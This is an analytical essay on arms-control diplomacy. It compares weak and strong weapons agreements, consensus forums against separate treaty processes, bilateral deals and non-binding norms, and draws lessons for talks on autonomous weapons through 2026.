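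In 1994 the parties tried to repair the omission by setting up a group, open to all of them, to negotiate a verification protocol. The group worked from January 1995 until the summer of 2001. By then the chair had produced a complete draft, which would have required states to declare their most relevant facilities, allow visits to them, and accept investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected both the draft and the approach behind it. The American delegate said that the protocol would "put national security and confidential business information at risk" and would still not detect a determined cheat.

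The first objection is an argument for less inspection and the second for more, but both can be true because of the secrecy problem that Coe and Vaynman describe. Laboratory equipment for making a vaccine can also make a weapon, so an inspector needs to see a great deal to tell which one a laboratory is making, but companies and biodefence laboratories will accept only a brief look.

The American rejection ended the talks, but it may not have been the only obstacle. Russia wanted definitions and thresholds that others feared would weaken the ban, and Iran and several developing countries wanted the protocol to loosen controls on exports of biological technology. The United States refused the chair's draft before those governments had to decide whether to accept it, so nobody can know how many others would have objected. The same is true of the countries that stayed quiet while Russia objected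 in November 2026.

In December 2022 the parties created a working group to develop measures to strengthen the convention, including on compliance and verification. Its mandate includes "possible legally-binding measures". The group was to finish by the end of 2025 if possible, and otherwise before the next review conference, due by 2027. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI-based verification system. This was a change of tone for the United States, which had ended the earlier talks. But in 2026, 25 years after the draft protocol failed, the convention still has no inspectors.

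### Small arms

In July 2001, a UN conference met in New York to limit the illegal trade in rifles, pistols and portable rockets, which kill more people than most of the weapons in this section. It produced the Programme of Action, a non-binding measure in which governments agreed to mark weapons during manufacture, keep records of them, manage their stockpiles, control exports, and meet regularly to discuss progress.

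Many states, particularly in Africa, had also wanted governments to stop supplying weapons to armed groups and to regulate civilian ownership. The United States opposed both. It said it would not accept measures against the constitutional right to bear arms, and that a ban on arming non-state groups would prevent governments from helping an oppressed people. The African governments gave way on the last night. The conference's president, a Colombian ambassador, then said he was disappointed that delegates had dropped both proposals because of "the concerns of one State".

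Under the programme, governments should apply national export rules that are "consistent with the existing responsibilities of States under relevant international law". The clause doesn't specify those responsibilities, so it adds no obligation for a government that denies having any. Türkiye used similar wording in September 2026, when it recorded that the expert group's text reflected only existing obligations.

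Governments built on parts of the programme. In 2005 they agreed on more detailed standards for marking and tracing weapons, again without legal force. A review conference in 2006 ended with no agreed result. In 2013 the General Assembly voted to adopt a binding treaty on arms exports, including small arms. But the treaty contains no general ban on supplying armed groups and no rule on civilian ownership. Both subjects were left out in 2001 and remain outside global agreements.

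### Does a weak agreement lead to a stronger one?

When states adopted the mines protocol in 1996, several delegates presented it as a start. Australia's called it a first step on the road to a global ban, and Switzerland's hoped it would be one step in a long march. Diplomats make the same argument for accepting a modest text on autonomous weapons. Critics reply that a weak agreement lets governments tell the public they have dealt with a problem. India's delegate raised a similar concern in 1996, saying that extending the protocol to civil wars without a complete ban only legitimised the use of "smart" mines.

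| First text | Stricter rules later in the same forum | Stricter rules later elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Gas and bacteriological weapons, 1925 | None | Treaties of 1972 and 1993 |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | None binding | None |
| Landmines, 1980 | Amended protocol, 1996 | Ban, 1997 |
| Incendiary weapons, 1980 | Extension to civil wars only, 2001 | None |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Extension to civil wars only, 2001 | None |
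| Small arms, 2001 | Non-binding tracing rules, 2005 | Treaty on arms exports, 2013 |
| Explosive remnants, 2003 | None | None on remnants in general |

Weak texts have sometimes become stronger, but seldom in the forum that wrote them. Within the CCW, only the mines protocol gained substantially stricter rules on the weapon itself, sixteen years after the original. The 2001 extension of the convention to civil wars was valuable because most modern wars are internal, but it applied existing rules to more conflicts without making them stricter.

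Governments had intended to do more. In a declaration adopted in 1996, they listed the production and stockpiling of blinding lasers, and compliance with the laser protocol, as questions to address in the future. Thirty years later, the protocol covers none of them. New Zealand and Japan wanted further work on anti-vehicle mines, and the parties discussed a protocol on these mines until 2006 without reaching agreement.

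The protocol on incendiary weapons has changed even less. It restricts attacks with these weapons in areas where civilians are concentrated, but permits their use against enemy soldiers. In 2021 twenty countries asked for talks on reviewing it, and Ireland proposed informal consultations, which would not have committed anyone to an amendment. Russia and Cuba blocked the proposal, according to Human Rights Watch. Weak protocols stay weak in a consensus forum because the states that limited the original text can also refuse to reopen it.

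The Geneva Protocol of 1925 is the best evidence that weak agreements can grow stronger. It came out of a conference on regulating the arms trade, and it prohibited the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and of bacteriological methods. An attempt to ban gas at the Hague conference of 1899 had not prevented its massive use in the First World War. *The Hague and Ottawa Conventions* (Rutherford, 1999) compares that conference with the later mine ban. The Geneva Protocol did not restrict producing or stockpiling the weapons and had no inspections. Many governments joined on the condition that they could retaliate in kind, which turned the ban into a promise not to use gas first.

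Yet this beginning led to a ban on possessing biological weapons in 1972 and one on possessing chemical weapons in 1993. The protocol helped by giving governments a rule they could use to criticise others, even those that had not joined. When the United States used tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, the General Assembly declared in 1969 that the protocol prohibited the use of such chemicals. The American government disputed this, but under pressure it sent the protocol back to the Senate, and it joined in 1975, fifty years after signing. *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (Maslen and Herby, 1998), written by two ICRC advisers, adds that the vast majority of states observed the 1925 rule, even though some took decades to ratify it.

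That compliance is hard to credit to the law alone. In the Second World War, the main powers in Europe had large stocks of gas and feared retaliation. Italy had used gas in Ethiopia a few years earlier, and Japan used it in China, where neither had to fear retaliation. The protocol also did nothing to stop states from building up the stocks that later treaties required them to destroy. The second ban came 47 years after the first, and the third came 68 years after the first, only when the Soviet Union accepted inspections. The protocol may have made the later treaties easier to conclude, but it did not determine their timing.

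The talks of the early 1970s are also a direct test of the claim that a partial agreement relieves pressure for a fuller one. Until then, states had discussed chemical and biological weapons together. When Britain proposed a separate ban on biological weapons, the Soviet Union and many non-aligned countries objected that it would weaken the case for dealing with chemical ones. The Soviet Union dropped its objection in 1971, and the biological convention obliged its parties to continue negotiating on chemical weapons in good faith. Those negotiations took another two decades. The critics had a point about the delay, but the chemical talks were stuck over inspections. Keeping the two kinds of weapons together would not have made inspections more acceptable to Moscow, and might have left the world with no ban on either.

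The weak text on landmines increased pressure for a ban. More than 40 states already supported one when the 1996 conference closed, and Maslen and Herby describe widespread dismay at the outcome. At the closing session, Canada announced that it would host a meeting for governments in favour of a ban. Rosert and Sauer say the weak result motivated the coalition that later wrote the treaty. World Politics Review argues more broadly that failures in consensus talks bring willing governments together and stigmatise those that used their veto.

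But the disappointment in 1996 led to a separate treaty because a large group already wanted something specific and had a government ready to lead it. The incendiary weapons protocol has also disappointed many of its parties, but no such group has formed. The small-arms programme of 2001 did not lead to a separate treaty on the two subjects that delegates had removed, either. A weak text can therefore give a movement an opportunity, but only if the movement already exists.

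The mine ban also took its definition of a transfer almost word for word from the mines protocol, and adapted the protocol's definition of a mine. Its first draft kept the protocol's word "primarily", and the ICRC and campaigners had to argue to get the word removed. Negotiators inherit the ambiguities of an earlier text along with its useful parts, which is a reason to word the 2026 description of autonomous weapons carefully, even though it is not binding.

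Relief from pressure is easiest to see among the states that want to keep the weapon. China, for example, said that it accepted the principles of the mine ban and cited a 1996 moratorium on mines that do not conform to the CCW protocol (United Nations, 2025). The weaker standard lets a government outside the ban present itself as a responsible owner of mines. Of the ten countries that had accepted the protocol but not the ban in 2008, eight were still outside the ban in 2025 (United Nations, 2025). They might have stayed outside even without the protocol, since their armies valued mines before 1996 and none of them had agreed to a ban when no weaker standard was available.

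A weak agreement can also matter because it still binds states that leave a stronger one. Latvia and Finland left the mine ban around the turn of 2026 because of the threat they saw from Russia. Both remain parties to the amended protocol of 1996, so any anti-personnel mines they lay must still be detectable, and must either self-destruct or be laid in a fenced area.

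## Do agreements get stronger when states leave the consensus forum?

When an unwilling government blocks a strong rule, other states can agree a treaty without that government, as they did on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. Or the most heavily armed states can negotiate among themselves, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over missiles and as the United States and China have started to do over AI.

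### How states adopted four treaties

In October 1996, five months after the CCW conference adopted its weak protocol on mines, 75 governments met in Ottawa to plan a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed the meeting by challenging them to return at the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) describes how the organisers selected the participants. To attend the Ottawa meeting, a government had to endorse a draft declaration calling for urgent negotiations. To participate fully in the final round in Oslo, it had to sign a second declaration, which committed it to a treaty by the end of 1997. Other governments could only observe.

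In Oslo a two-thirds majority could change the text. The United States took part and asked for a geographic exception, with the Korean peninsula in mind, and for the right to make reservations. Under the CCW's rules it could have blocked the treaty until it got them. In Oslo the other states refused and finished the treaty on 18 September 1997. More than 120 states signed it that December, but the United States never joined.

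The cluster-munitions treaty followed the same pattern. Norway announced separate talks on the last day of the CCW's failed 2006 conference, 46 states endorsed the goal of a ban in February 2007, and 107 adopted the treaty in Dublin in May 2008. A core group of governments wrote the drafts and did not put disputed wording in square brackets, so a government that disliked a clause had to persuade the others to change it and could not leave its own version in the text as an option. Two-thirds of the participants could again have outvoted the rest. But the negotiators still made concessions with the United States in mind, although it was absent. Several of them were its military allies, and Article 21 lets members' forces take part in joint operations with countries that may use cluster munitions.

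The nuclear-weapon ban came from the UN General Assembly. In 2015, a conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, ended without agreement. A year later, 123 states voted to open negotiations on a ban. The nuclear-armed states stayed away from the negotiations, and the others adopted the treaty in July 2017. The Netherlands voted against it, and one state abstained.

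The choice of participants probably contributed more to this success than majority voting, which Human Rights Watch credits with much of it. In the five-state example, if state A stays away, the other four can agree by consensus on any rule up to 8 instead of 2. Nobody called a vote on the final text in Oslo or Dublin, although the possibility of one may have made reluctant delegations more flexible, as Human Rights Watch argues. Only the nuclear ban needed a vote to overcome an objection from a participating state.

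States drafted the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons, at conferences that worked by consensus. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria objected to the final text. A few days later, its supporters took the same text to a vote in the General Assembly, with the same states participating. More than 150 states voted for it and only the three objectors voted against, while China, India and Russia abstained.

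The vote overcame opposition from three governments but didn't make the treaty stronger, because the drafters had already accommodated the large exporters. Under the treaty, a government must refuse an export if it knows the weapons would be used for genocide or certain other atrocities. Otherwise, it must refuse only if it finds an "overriding" risk of serious harm, and each government judges that risk for itself.

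| Treaty | How states decided | Main states outside | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine ban, 1997 | Two-thirds majority available but not used | China, India, Israel, Russia, United States | 162 in 2026 |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Two-thirds majority available but not used | China, Russia, United States | 110 in 2022 |
| Arms exports, 2013 | Drafted by consensus, adopted by majority vote | India, Russia, United States | More than 110 |
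| Nuclear weapons, 2017 | Adopted by majority vote | All nuclear-armed states | 68 in 2022 |

### What changed for members

Members of the mine ban must destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten. By 2022 they had destroyed more than 55 million mines, according to Human Rights Watch. Finland and Poland each destroyed about a million. Members of the cluster-munitions treaty had destroyed 99 percent of their declared stocks, nearly 1.5 million munitions containing 178 million bomblets. Human Rights Watch campaigned for both treaties, but these are counts of weapons that armies had bought and kept for use, so both treaties had real depth.

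Up to 2022 there were also no reports of any member using cluster munitions. That may have changed. A headline from ICBL-CMC, the joint campaign against mines and cluster munitions, mentions calls for Mali, a member, to investigate, but such calls do not establish that Mali used them.

The nuclear ban requires much less of the states that joined it. None of them owned nuclear weapons, so their compliance is weak evidence that the treaty changed their behavior. It does stop them from hosting another country's weapons or helping to build them, but few had plans to do either. The effect of the Arms Trade Treaty is also hard to detect, because each exporter decides for itself whether its sales comply. Britain and France, both members, kept supplying Saudi Arabia during its war in Yemen, and the British government maintained that its sales were lawful.

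### What changed for outsiders

The political scientist Charli Carpenter wrote in World Politics Review that such treaties "dramatically altered even the behavior of nonsignatories". She gave no figures, and the American record supports only a weaker claim. The United States last used anti-personnel mines on a large scale in 1991 and stopped exporting them in 1992, both before the mine ban treaty, so the treaty cannot have started its restraint. In 2014 it adopted most of the treaty's rules for every region except the Korean peninsula. The Trump administration dropped that policy in 2020, and President Biden restored it in 2022 but sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), the investigative group Bellingcat used satellite images in 2026 to suggest that American aircraft had dropped mines in Iran,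 and the White House refused to comment.

American policy on cluster munitions followed a similar course. Weeks after the Dublin conference, the Pentagon decided that after 2018 it would no longer use cluster munitions that left more than 1 percent of their bomblets unexploded. It dropped the deadline in 2017, and in 2023 the United States supplied older cluster munitions to Ukraine. The change in industry lasted longer. Textron, the last American manufacturer, stopped making them in 2016 and cited the political climate as one reason. The timing of these decisions suggests that the two bans put pressure on the United States even though it had not joined them. But policies adopted under that kind of pressure are easier to reverse than a treaty, and the United States later reversed its policies on both weapons.

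The evidence is weaker for the nuclear ban. In January 2022 the five main nuclear powers jointly declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Carpenter suggested that the ban might have contributed to this declaration, but the wording dates from a 1985 summit between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. In February 2022, Russia invaded Ukraine and put its nuclear forces on heightened alert.

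Comparing casualties inside and outside the mine ban exaggerates the treaty's effect, because governments that are at war, or expect to be, are less likely to give up mines. Mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, about half of them (3,493) in Myanmar and Syria, which do not belong to the treaty. Landmine Monitor (2025), the campaign's annual report, also attributed most of the previous year's increase to countries outside the ban, mainly Myanmar and Syria. Member countries still have casualties, including almost 500 in Afghanistan, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026).

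### The withdrawals from the mine ban

Until 2025 no state had left the mine ban. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawals that December, and Finland and Poland were due to follow in early 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*. All five share a border with Russia, which never joined and has used mines extensively in Ukraine. Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million anti-personnel mines, and Finland plans to start producing a million in 2028, about as many as it destroyed after joining.

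Ukraine has stayed in the treaty but says it has suspended the treaty's operation. The treaty does not allow suspension, and a member that gives six months' notice of withdrawal remains bound if it is at war when the notice runs out, until the war ends. Landmine Monitor's 2026 report says Ukraine has been making and using anti-personnel mines, some 3D-printed and some dropped by drones.

The withdrawals are further evidence that the ban was deep, since a government has no reason to leave an agreement that doesn't constrain it. They also suggest a weakness in treaties that omit the main military powers. Finland and Poland could do without mines while they thought a Russian attack unlikely. When they changed their minds, staying in looked like a one-sided sacrifice because the treaty did not bind Russia. Lithuania had already left the cluster-munitions treaty in March 2025, for much the same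 reason.

Most members have stayed in the treaty. It had 166 members before the withdrawals and has 162 now, because five states left and Lebanon joined. Lebanon did so during a conflict, even though its neighbour Israel is not a member. So a rival's absence does not keep every government out, and it probably matters less to a government whose own civilians are being hurt by mines.

### Breadth against depth

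Political scientists and economists have long argued that agreements with many members tend to be shallow. Barrett (1994) gave one reason in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*. No world government can force a state to stay in a treaty, so each member must be better off staying than leaving. He concluded that such a treaty can keep many members only when cooperation would achieve little more than the states acting alone.

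A simple version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose 100 states each decide whether to give up something that harms everyone. A state that gives it up loses 10 units, but every state, including that one, gains 4. If three states sign a treaty to give it up, each gains 12 and loses 10, so each is 2 units better off. None of them has a reason to leave, because the remaining two would then gain 8 and lose 10, so they would quit the treaty too, and the state that left first would lose its 2 units. But a fourth state would do better by staying out, since it would gain 12 units from the other three outside the treaty and only 6 after its own losses inside. Membership therefore stops at three, although if all 100 states joined, each would be 390 units better off than with no treaty.

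Now suppose the benefit to each state is only 0.3 units. By the same reasoning, the treaty holds with a larger membership of 34, but full cooperation would bring each state only 20 units, much less than before.

Barrett was writing about pollution, where one country's clean-up benefits its neighbours whether they contribute or not. Landmines differ, because a country that stops laying mines and clears the old ones mostly protects its own people. It gains from the ban even if nobody else joins, so it has little reason to wait for others. That may be why the mine ban was both broad and deep. Autonomous weapons look harder to restrict than either pollution or landmines, because a state that gives them up protects few of its own citizens and may be worse off than before if its rivals keep theirs.

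Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) argued in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* that a group that starts with its keenest members and admits others later can reach deeper cooperation than one that includes everybody from the beginning. In the five-state example, C, D and E could adopt a rule of 8 by majority, since C wants 6, D wants 8 and E wants 9. B could join later, because 8 is just within its limit. The treaty would then have four members at a depth of 8, whereas talks among all five would have ended at 2 or below. Newcomers have to accept the existing rules, which the founders can refuse to weaken.

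Gilligan (2004) objected, in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, that the trade-off depends on every member having the same duties. If a treaty can require 2 from state A and 8 from the others, admitting A doesn't weaken anyone else's obligations. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, lets five members keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to the rest, and nearly every country has joined it.

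Unequal duties are harder to arrange in arms control than in most other fields. If A and B are military rivals, B will probably not accept a limit of 8 while A accepts 2, because the gap would put B in danger. Unequal limits also cause resentment. The naval treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of large warships for every five allowed to Britain or the United States, and Japan gave notice to leave in 1934. Supporters of the nuclear ban object to the division between nuclear "haves" and "have-nots", and their treaty imposes the same prohibition on every member. Gilligan's point applies best to differences that leave no state vulnerable, such as the extra time that the chemical weapons negotiators gave Russia to start destroying its stocks.

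One crude way to compare a broad agreement with a deep one is to multiply depth by the share of the weapons covered.

| Agreement | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Depth 2, covering all the weapons | 2 × 100% | 2 |
| Depth 8, covering a quarter of them | 8 × 25% | 2 |
| The same, and outsiders adopt a depth of 1 under pressure | (8 × 25%) + (1 × 75%) | 2.75 |
| Depth 8, after members with half the covered weapons leave | 8 × 12.5% | 1 |

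The first two agreements come out equal, but the simple product leaves out how states react to one another. The third row adds pressure on outsiders, which seems to have influenced American policy for a few years. The fourth adds reciprocity: members keep their promises partly because their rivals make the same ones. When rivals stay out, members may leave, as five did from the mine ban. Outsiders could also build more weapons because the members have disarmed, which would lower the result further. The calculation also treats every weapon as equally dangerous, but a quarter of the world's autonomous weapons would matter more if they belonged to countries at war than to countries at peace.

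### A treaty on autonomous weapons outside the CCW

Human Rights Watch proposed in 2022 that supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons should stop waiting for the CCW. They could hold independent talks, as states did on mines and cluster munitions, or negotiate through the General Assembly, as states did for the nuclear ban. Either way, participants would commit to the goal at the start, decide by vote and set a short deadline. The three earlier processes took seven to fifteen months. Campaign groups and international organisations would also take part, as they did in the talks on mines and cluster munitions.

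The main argument for staying in the CCW is that it keeps the leading military powers in the talks. Human Rights Watch replied that separate talks would be open to every state, and that two-thirds of the countries that had produced or used cluster munitions took part in the process to ban them, along with more than half of those that stockpiled them. But taking part is a weaker commitment than joining, and China, Russia and the United States did neither. Human Rights Watch also argued that the absence of nuclear-armed states from the 2017 nuclear-ban talks had helped, because nobody was there to oppose ambitious provisions. Their absence did allow a stronger text, but it is also why the treaty covers no nuclear weapons.

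The case for consensus depends on what the CCW would produce. If the instrument due by 2028 only restates existing law, its depth will be close to zero, and it will achieve little even with 128 countries on board. If it reached a depth of 2, a separate treaty with a depth of 8 would have to cover a quarter of all autonomous weapons to match it. With most of the leading military powers outside, the separate treaty would probably cover less than that at first. To achieve more than the CCW instrument, it would then have to influence states that had not joined, which is harder when the weapon has no recognisable injury to campaign against.

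States could negotiate a treaty elsewhere and keep talking in the CCW. Human Rights Watch pointed out that the 2019 guiding principles call the CCW "an appropriate framework" for the subject, which implies that there could be others. But diplomats have limited time, and a government helping to write a separate ban may find it harder to work for a weaker text in the CCW.

In early 2022 Carpenter predicted that governments would not wait another five years to meet about a treaty and that "the next time they do, it won't be in Geneva". They were still meeting there in November 2026, and the states that favour a treaty had largely chosen to. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (Automated Decision Research, 2026) quotes a September 2025 joint statement in which 42 of these states said they were ready to negotiate "within the CCW". Even the General Assembly, where no state has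 a veto, called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations" in its October 2026 resolution, as quoted in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). By November Human Rights Watch was also asking for a CCW protocol, to be negotiated within a year.

The states that want a binding treaty on autonomous weapons seem numerous enough to start talks outside the consensus forum. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reports their number midway through the November conference. That is more than the 75 governments that met in Ottawa in 1996 and about twice the 46 that began the talks on cluster munitions. But their support for a binding instrument does not mean they have offered to write one without the United States or Russia. Some may share Singapore's doubts about a treaty that those countries do not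 join.

They also lack a leader. Carpenter described the CCW as the place where campaigners recruit sympathetic governments, and said that the next step needed a state willing to host and pay for separate talks. Canada and Norway each announced such talks as a CCW conference was closing. Press reports on the end of the November 2026 conference mention no similar offer. In 2022, some officials told Human Rights Watch privately that they were also reluctant to leave because they feared appearing to have negotiated in Geneva in bad faith. The two-year mandate adopted in November gives them the same reason to wait until 2028.

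There may be a third route inside the convention. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) points to Article 8, which lets a state propose a new protocol in writing to the UN Secretary-General. If a majority of the parties agree, now at least 65, he must convene a conference open to all states. The campaign counted 66 parties that had said they were ready to negotiate from the expert group's text, so the supporters may already have just enough votes.

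A majority could open negotiations this way but might not be able to finish them. Under Article 8, such a conference adopts protocols "in the same manner as this Convention", and states adopted the convention by consensus in 1980. Russia could argue that protocols therefore still require consensus. Supporters could dispute that reading, and they would at least have a conference solely on a protocol, rather than an expert group that has yet to recommend whether its instrument should be binding. According to A News, the ICRC said in the days after the November conference that states "must find a way" to answer the General Assembly's call for negotiations. The ICRC did not name a forum.

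### Agreements between two states

The other option is to negotiate with fewer states. When only two take part, no third government can block the result, and each can offer the restraint the other wants. If agreements are weak mainly because too many states are involved, two states should reach a much stronger agreement than 128.

Under consensus, a larger group is more likely to include a state that blocks agreement. If each state independently had a 5 percent chance of wanting no rule at all, a group of two would have no blocker about 90 percent of the time, and a group of 128 about 0.14 percent of the time. This calculation assumes that every state is equally likely to block. In the talks on autonomous weapons, however, the firmest opponents of binding rules include Russia and the United States, and a smaller group would need at least one of them to be worth forming. Removing more than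 a hundred willing states from the talks would not make either of them more willing to accept binding rules.

The American and Soviet missile agreements allow a better test, because the number of parties stayed at two while the results varied widely. The 1972 freeze on launchers was shallow, while the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles went much deeper and let inspectors into each country's bases. The Soviet government's view of its interests was mainly what had changed, after Gorbachev decided he wanted to spend less on the arms race and could accept inspectors. The same change opened the way to the chemical weapons treaty, which 39 states were negotiating by consensus. So in this period a change of interests produced deep agreements in both a small forum and a large one, whereas having only two parties had not been enough in 1972.

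Having few parties may have made the agreements easier to check. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes how the two governments at first relied on satellites and presumably spies. Under the later treaties, they also told each other the number, types and locations of their weapons. They confirmed these lists with on-site inspections, which mostly involved simple measurements, and used radar to track missile tests. Baker found no known major failure of this stronger system. The parties made at most a few known attempts at serious violations, and the system detected all of them.

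Being able to detect violations did not keep the 1987 treaty in force. The United States concluded that Russia had tested and deployed a banned missile, and after years of complaints it withdrew in 2019. By then it had another reason to leave, because China, which had never been a party, had built a large force of the missiles that the treaty banned for the United States and Russia. An agreement between two states therefore has the same weakness as the mine ban, because a country that did not sign can make it look like a bad deal.

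The statement on nuclear weapons that Presidents Biden and Xi made in November 2024 is a much weaker test, because it probably required little of either government. The United States, Britain and France had already declared that humans would keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, and in May 2024 an American official had urged China and Russia to say the same. There is no public sign that China had planned to let software order a launch. The statement provides for no inspections and does not define human control, which in some sense includes a leader approving a launch within minutes because a computer has reported an attack. The statement's depth is therefore close to zero, though it could still be useful if it gives officials in either country an argument against future proposals to automate more of the process.

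The number of parties is also unlikely to explain why the statement says so little. Only the United States and China negotiated it, so any stronger wording was missing because one of them did not want it or neither had thought of it. Their 2026 talks on AI can be judged the same way. If the talks lead to limits that both countries have resisted in Geneva, that would be good evidence that the CCW's size and consensus rule were a large part of the problem. If they lead only to further dialogue and general principles, the more likely explanation is that neither government yet wants a limit enough to accept one itself.

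A two-country agreement would also cover a smaller share of autonomous weapons than US-Soviet agreements could of nuclear ones. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union owned well over 90 percent of the world's nuclear warheads, so a deep agreement between them was also broad. Drones are cheap and many countries make them. If the United States and China agreed on strict limits, both would know that manufacturers in Israel, Russia, Türkiye and Ukraine could carry on as before.

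Agreements on developing powerful AI might suit two countries better, because training the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips, and American and Chinese companies do most of it. Baker argues that inspecting those chips could become about as manageable as nuclear inspections were, if researchers first find affordable ways to check the hardware without exposing private data or code. He also recommends starting with a limited system that governments can extend later. Each of the strongest nuclear inspection systems replaced a weaker one, and the United States and the Soviet Union let inspectors count their intermediate-range missiles before the long-range missiles they relied on most.

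## When have non-binding limits on weapons held?

A non-binding limit on a weapon can be a code of conduct, a set of norms or a moratorium, which is a halt that a government can end whenever it likes. In 2011, two years before governments took up autonomous weapons at the UN, *International Governance of Autonomous Military Robots*, by Marchant, Allenby and colleagues, listed codes of conduct among the possible ways to govern armed robots.

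Non-binding limits have a mixed record with other weapons. None of the five main nuclear powers has carried out a confirmed nuclear test since 1996, although the treaty that bans these tests has never entered into force. In 2015 the same five governments and every other UN member endorsed norms against using computer networks to damage one another's essential services, but several of the five have faced accusations of doing so ever since.

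### Why a government may accept more without a legal duty

Scholars call non-binding measures "soft law". In an influential 2000 article, Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal treated softness as a matter of degree. Shaffer and Pollack (2010) explain in *Hard vs. Soft Law* that an agreement can be soft because it lacks legal force, because its wording is vague, or because no court or other outside body can interpret and enforce it. By this standard, even a binding treaty is partly soft if its duties are vague and it has no inspectors.

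Abbott and Snidal thought governments often have good reasons to prefer soft agreements. These are easier to negotiate and intrude less on sovereignty, and governments can revise them as they learn more. For weapons, the biggest attraction is probably that they are easy to leave. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government gains 2 units from a rule while relations with its rivals stay calm, because they hold back too. There is also a 20 percent chance that a serious threat will appear, and the government would then lose 15 units by obeying. If the rule is binding and it must obey either way, it expects to lose 1.4 units, since (0.8 × 2) − (0.2 × 15) = −1.4, so it refuses. If the rule is not binding, it can drop the rule when the threat appears and lose only 1 unit, from embarrassment. It then expects to gain 1.4 units, since (0.8 × 2) − (0.2 × 1) = 1.4, so it accepts.

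The difference between binding and non-binding limits is smaller in practice, because most arms treaties also let members leave, usually with notice. Still, rivals know how easily a government can drop a non-binding rule, so its promise reassures them less. The consequences of leaving will not stop a government that expects to gain more by breaking its word than it would lose.

Abbott and Snidal expected governments to choose binding rules when cooperation is valuable and cheating is tempting. Breaking a binding rule does more damage to a government's reputation, and such a rule often requires a national law that people at home can use against the government. Arms control usually meets both conditions. But governments also badly want to keep their freedom in this field, so resistance to a binding rule tends to grow along with the case for one.

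A non-binding pledge also doesn't need the domestic approval that a treaty does. President Clinton sent the nuclear test-ban treaty to the Senate in 1997, and two years later 48 senators voted for it and 51 against, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests*. The treaty needed 67 votes to pass. The United States continued its halt in testing without any such vote.

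Research on the environment supports part of this theory. *Soft Law, Hard Law, and Effective Implementation of International Environmental Norms* (Skjærseth, Stokke and Wettestad, 2006) compared binding and non-binding agreements on the North Sea, cross-border air pollution and fishing subsidies. Governments accepted more ambitious goals when these were not binding. Having greater freedom over which states took part and which sectors to concentrate on mattered more than being able to skip ratification or worry less about the cost of complying. The mine ban suggests something similar, since its organisers got a strong text largely by choosing the participants.

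Binding agreements did better once governments had to act on them. Negotiators prepared them more thoroughly, which made a change in behaviour more likely unless the targets had been watered down. Skjærseth and colleagues note that states can also build strict reviews into non-binding agreements. They found that ambitious non-binding goals put pressure on reluctant governments in later talks on binding rules, although this depended on political attention and reasonable agreement about the risks. These findings come from three environmental cases, in which a country that missed a pollution target did not gain a military advantage over its neighbours.

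### How many governments does a rule need?

In 1998 the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described how a norm, or shared standard of proper behaviour, spreads among states. Its supporters must first persuade governments one at a time. Once a critical mass has adopted the norm, others follow quickly, even with little pressure from their own citizens, because they want approval abroad and do not want to look like outlaws. Eventually governments may take the norm for granted, as they do the protection of medical staff in war.

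Finnemore and Sikkink suggested that this turning point rarely comes before about a third of all states have adopted the norm. In one of their main examples, votes for women, it took more than eighty years of campaigning, until 1930, for twenty states to adopt the norm, about a third of those that then existed. Another 48 or so followed in the next twenty years. On landmines, 60 governments supported a ban by May 1997, and twice as many signed the treaty that December.

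Which governments support a norm also matters. Finnemore and Sikkink called a state critical if the norm could not achieve its purpose without that state. Britain and France produced mines, so their decision to support the ban in 1997 mattered more than support from a country with no mines to give up. The ban still spread without the United States, so a norm does not need the support of every critical state. Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledged that nobody had yet explained why norms reach a turning point or how to predict when one will.

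The number of governments that endorse a limit on a weapon is a poor guide to what the weapon's owners will do, because a government that doesn't own the weapon gives up nothing by endorsing the limit. Many declarations gain more than 65 endorsements, about a third of the UN's 193 members, on the day they open for support.

### Did the rule cause the restraint?

Even when the owners hold back, the rule may not be the reason. The legal scholar Kal Raustiala, whom Shaffer and Pollack quote, calls a rule effective only if it caused the behaviour.

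It is easy to credit the wrong rule for an improvement, as happened with air pollution. *The relative effectiveness of overlapping international institutions* compared trends in countries under different rules and found that a European Union directive explained the apparent effect of the Sofia Protocol, a UN agreement on emissions. The directive covered some of the same countries and probably worked better because the European Union could enforce it. The Sofia Protocol is formally a treaty, but a soft one in Abbott and Snidal's sense.

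Researchers can rarely make this comparison for weapons, because too few states own them. Researchers must instead rely on weaker evidence, such as whether the restraint began before the rule, whether it continued when circumstances changed, and how states that had not accepted the rule behaved.

### The halt in nuclear tests

Governments carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1996. The Stimson Center's *Never a More Important Time to Halt a Nuclear Arms Race* explains that an explosive test checks a weapon's performance, reliability, safety and the size of its explosion. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans all such explosions. Its negotiators worked by consensus, and in August 1996 India's opposition helped end the talks without agreement. The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty by vote on 10 September, according to Peace and Health Blog's *30 years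 later* (2026).

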